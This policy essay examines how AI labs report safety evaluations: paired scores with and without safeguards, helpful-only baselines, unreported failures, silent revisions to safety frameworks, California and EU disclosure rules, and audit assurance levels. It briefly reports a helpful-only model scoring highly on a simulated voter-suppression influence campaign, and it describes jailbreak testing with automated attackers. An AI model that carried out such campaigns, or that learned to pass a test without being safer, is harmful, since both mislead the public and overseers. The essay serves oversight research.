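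The "without" version needs a precise definition too. Suppose a model fails 10% of the time before a lab adds a new filter and 6% afterwards. The filter's effect is 4 percentage points. If the lab instead compared against a helpful-only model, which is trained to comply with almost any request, the "before" figure might be 90%, and the lab could advertise an 84-point improvement. Most of that would come from ordinary refusal training. Bowen and colleagues add that a helpful-only model may not exist until a lab builds one for the test, because labs often train for helpfulness and refusal together. Some models that Meta had tested "without guardrails" still refused requests, and using such a model as the baseline would make a lab's safeguards look weaker than they are.

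Helpful-only models are still useful for studying refusal training itself. Anthropic told a helpful-only version of Fable 5.1's underlying model to run simulated influence campaigns, including one to discourage people from voting. The helpful-only version scored 29.5 out of 32 on that task, while the fully trained model refused to take part. Anthropic also reported results for both versions of Claude Opus 5.

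### Failures, dates and repeated tests

Ablations mislead if labs publish only the successes. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) proposes a format for reporting AI tests in which developers state whether they tested earlier versions of a model without reporting the results, and whether the published scores come from a version other than the released one. Developers would also describe what they have done about the "file drawer" problem, in which unwelcome results go unpublished.

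A lab that wants to keep its plans secret could still offer evidence that it isn't hiding failures. Before each experiment, it would write down the design and publish a hash, a short code calculated from the document. Nobody can read the plan from the hash, but if the lab later releases the document, anyone can check that the two match. If a lab publishes hashes for ten experiments and reports on three, outsiders will know that seven are unreported.

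Dated logs can also be incomplete. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) traced 710 commitments through successive versions of labs' safety frameworks and checked whether the labs' own descriptions of each revision mentioned the important changes. The descriptions did not properly identify 64% of these changes by a strict standard, or 30% by a lenient standard that accepts a vague mention of the right group of commitments. Three quarters of the traced changes weakened or removed a commitment, and labs were more likely to leave out a weakening (70%) than a strengthening (52%).

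A system based on Claude did the first round of coding, and Zhu reviewed about a third of the entries individually. No other person coded the data independently, so the exact percentages may be off, but the case for publishing marked-up policies doesn't depend on them. Anthropic publishes marked-up copies that show every edit to its Responsible Scaling Policy. In the revision Zhu checked in full, the marked-up copy showed all five important changes, while the written summaries missed two. Labs have also replaced nine files with altered text under the same address or version number, so anyone who wants to track changes to a policy needs saved copies.

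Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety* page lists four versions of its framework between May 2024 and April 2026. Analysts can compare the versions to see how the lab's promises changed, but a framework's history doesn't show when practices changed. A practice log would record, for example, the day a filter went live, which models it covered, what else changed that week and why the lab acted.

The tests also need a log of changes and corrections, because analysts who rely on the originally published scores can end up with wrong data. OpenAI warns that scores in its older system cards are generally not comparable with new ones, because its policies, graders and questions change. Nineteen days after publishing the GPT-6 Astra card, it corrected the model's scores on a health benchmark because it had set up the test wrongly. Anthropic discloses that Gray Swan had mislabelled some results in earlier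 cards as coming from models tested without reasoning, when the models had in fact been reasoning. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 also has a dated list of corrections.

A fixed test avoids much of this, provided the lab runs it on every version. In 2025, Fortune's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro model card published* quoted Google as saying that it would issue a fuller safety report "once per model family". The scores would then not show the effect of a practice introduced between two models in the same family. When a lab adopts a new test, it should also keep running the old one for at least a few releases, because otherwise nobody can tell whether scores improved because the model is safer or because the test is easier.

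Checkpoints would let researchers trace a behaviour to a stage of training, as they already can with some open models. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes three levels of access for outside testers: sending prompts and reading answers, seeing some of the model's internal numbers, and examining and retraining the whole model. The length of access also matters, and Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. To compare models over several years, testers also need labs to keep old versions available.

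### What the law requires labs to publish

California's SB 53 requires covered developers to publish a report whenever they release a new or substantially modified frontier model. ZwillGen, a law firm, says the report must include basic details such as the release date, languages and intended uses. According to Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act*, large developers must also summarise their risk assessments, the results and the role of any outside evaluators, but may redact trade secrets.

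These reports are useful for building a dataset because they date each model and could show which models had outside testing, so an analyst can link practices to individual models rather than to whole labs. They are much less useful for measuring the effects of those practices. Under SB 53, whose approach a California State Assembly committee called "very light-touch", a lab can summarise its results in words, without giving scores for the model with its safeguards off or saying which practices changed since the last release. The required assessment covers only catastrophic risks. Jones Day's *California Enacts SB 53 Setting New Standards for Frontier AI Safety Disclosures* (2025) explains that these involve the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, so a model could become much more sycophantic without any change in its report.

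California requires a lab that changes its framework to publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. Zhu argues that a list of the changes would be more useful, because a lab can explain why it revised a document without saying what it removed.

The EU has come closer to asking for paired data. Bowen and colleagues quote the second draft of its code of practice, which called for model reports to compare a model's assessed risk with and without its mitigations. That is the right comparison, but "assessed risk" could mean an expert's judgement rather than scores from the same test in both conditions. Labs send their model reports to the EU's AI Office, and the public sees at most a summary. The AI Office may therefore be able to estimate effects that nobody else can. It could publish the average difference across labs for each kind of safeguard, without naming the labs.

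California should also require labs to state, for every safety test they cite, the score with and without the relevant safeguard, the number of prompts, and the date and version of the model. This would help outsiders evaluate safety practices more than a longer report would.

### Who checks the disclosures

Detailed disclosures are of little use if they are false. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) that indicate how much confidence an audit deserves.

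| Level | Time and estimated cost | What auditors could check | What they could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–600,000 | Scores with safety filters on and off | Gaps between documents and actual practice |
| AAL-2 | Months; $1 million or more | A sample of the lab's own tests, and whether the tested model is the one it released | Problems outside the sample; sophisticated fraud |
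| AAL-3 | Several years; several million dollars a year | Most concealment, including large secret training runs | Very sophisticated deception |
| AAL-4 | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Deliberate deception, including small secret training runs | Unknown methods of evasion |

They recommend AAL-1 for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. In January 2026, they considered the two highest levels not yet feasible. They call their cost estimates very uncertain. Several of them work for organisations that already test labs' models, including METR and Apollo Research, and might gain work from more auditing.

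An auditor at AAL-1 could already produce the most valuable disclosure in the ranking by repeating a test with the filters off. At AAL-2, auditors would also check for selective reporting. They would read records of release decisions and interview staff to learn whether a lab followed its own rules for a particular model. These records and interviews are the only part of the proposal likely to produce evidence soon on practices that benchmarks can't measure.

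An auditor that depends on the lab for its next contract has a reason to be lenient. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested how much this matters in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. The Indian state of Gujarat required certain factories to have outside auditors measure their pollution, and the factories normally chose and paid these auditors. In an experiment with 473 factories, about half kept this system. For the rest, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool, and sent other inspectors to repeat some of the measurements. In the second year, they also paid auditors more for accurate reports.

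Under the usual system, auditors tended to report pollution just below the legal limit when the true level was above it. Auditors in the new system were about 80% less likely to pass a factory that was exceeding the limit. The factories they audited then reduced their pollution, which suggests that honest reports can change behavior if a regulator acts on them.

Because the researchers changed several things at once, the experiment can't show whether random assignment, central payment or the repeat measurements mattered most. AI labs could likewise pay into a common fund, a regulator could draw an auditor for each lab from a list of qualified ones, and a second team could rerun a tenth of the tests. Under the White House Accord, by contrast, each company hires its own auditor. Brundage and colleagues would require someone other than the audited company to pay the auditor, but only at AAL-3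 and above. The Gujarat results are a good reason to require this at lower levels too.

However, AI audits would be harder to check than pollution readings because some of what they cover can't be repeated, such as the meeting at which managers decided whether to delay a release. A second team can rerun a benchmark, just as an inspector can return to a chimney and measure again.

### Whether publishing changes conduct

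Supporters of disclosure often hope it will make companies behave better, as well as help outsiders study them. The classic example is a 1998 Los Angeles County rule that made restaurants display a letter grade for hygiene in their windows. Jin and Leslie (2003), in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, found that inspection scores rose and that hospital admissions for food-related illness fell by about 20% compared with the rest of California.

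Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) re-examined the second finding with more data in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, and the finding did not hold up. The largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history had struck Southern California before the grades were introduced, so illness was unusually high and would have fallen anyway. A placebo test on other Southern California counties, which had not changed their grading, showed the same apparent benefit.

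The higher inspection scores are weaker evidence than the hospital data would have been. Restaurants may have become cleaner, but inspectors may also have become reluctant to give an 89 when 90 earned an A. So the Los Angeles case is no longer good evidence that publishing grades prevented illness, though it doesn't show that the grades were useless.

Public safety scores for AI could go wrong in the same way. If labs have to publish results on one test, those results will probably improve, either because the models are safer or because labs have learned to pass the test. To tell which, a regulator should keep a second, unpublished test to serve the same purpose as the hospital data. The regulator should also start measuring well before the disclosure rule takes effect, because such rules often follow an unusually bad period.

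### What labs object to

Trade secrets are a good reason to withhold some information, but not most of what the ranking covers. A lab can publish two scores showing that a filter works without revealing how it works. Training methods and checkpoints are more sensitive. Charnock and colleagues warn that testers who see a model's internal numbers may be able to work out its size and design, and that testers who visit several labs could carry knowledge from one to another. They suggest measures that other industries already use, such as temporary accounts, records of every file opened, and rooms where visitors can read documents but not remove them. For an ablation, a lab could publish the size of the effect and show the training recipe only to an auditor.

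Misuse is a more serious concern. Criminals could use published scores for unprotected models to decide which model is most worth jailbreaking or stealing. A thief could also use a helpful-only model that a lab had built for testing. Bowen and colleagues reply that labs can restrict access to these models and give the details to a government institute, which would publish a summary. At a minimum, they want labs to say whether a model passes a danger threshold.

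Reporting only whether a score is above a threshold would be of little use for estimating a practice's effect. If the threshold is 60% and safeguards lower a score from 78% to 62%, the lab would report "above the threshold" both times. Publishing the proportional change would be better. A statement such as "The safeguards stopped 78% of successful attacks" describes the practice's effect without letting a criminal work out how capable the unprotected model is.

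Paired scores would add little cost, since the lab has already built the model and the safeguard. Even an AAL-1 audit would cost less than 1% of what it takes to develop a leading model. Staff time is scarcer than money, especially in the last weeks before a release, but a lab that keeps the model and the old settings can run the remaining comparisons a month after launch and estimate the effect just as well.

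Studies with human participants are slower and more expensive. METR published an account of a trial in which 153 novices spent eight weeks on laboratory biology tasks, some with AI and some with only the internet. The trial cost $1.9 million, and four new frontier models came out while it was running. AI did not significantly raise the novices' success across the three core tasks, which surprised many experts. The account's author, who helped run the trial, proposes holding such trials about twice a year instead of for every release. Most of the cost is fixed, so adding another model is fairly cheap. A future trial could therefore also study safeguards by giving one group a model with its filters on and another group the same model with them off, under close supervision.

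Training on published tests would make the scores meaningless, so labs reasonably resist releasing their questions, but they can still publish the scores. OpenAI also made its jailbreak tests for GPT-6 Astra more informative by drawing half of the prompts in each from an automated attacker that it had not used to produce training data. If the model had resisted only the attacker used in training, outsiders could have concluded that it had learned that attacker's patterns.

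Outside testers have the opposite worry, that labs will see their test questions. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, the ARC Prize Foundation declined to run its private reasoning test on Claude Fable 5 because Anthropic would have retained the prompts. A lab may want to keep prompts to investigate misuse. Secure computing environments could protect the questions by letting a tester run them on a model without either side seeing the other's secrets. Brundage and colleagues report that Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tried one, so far only on small models not in commercial use.
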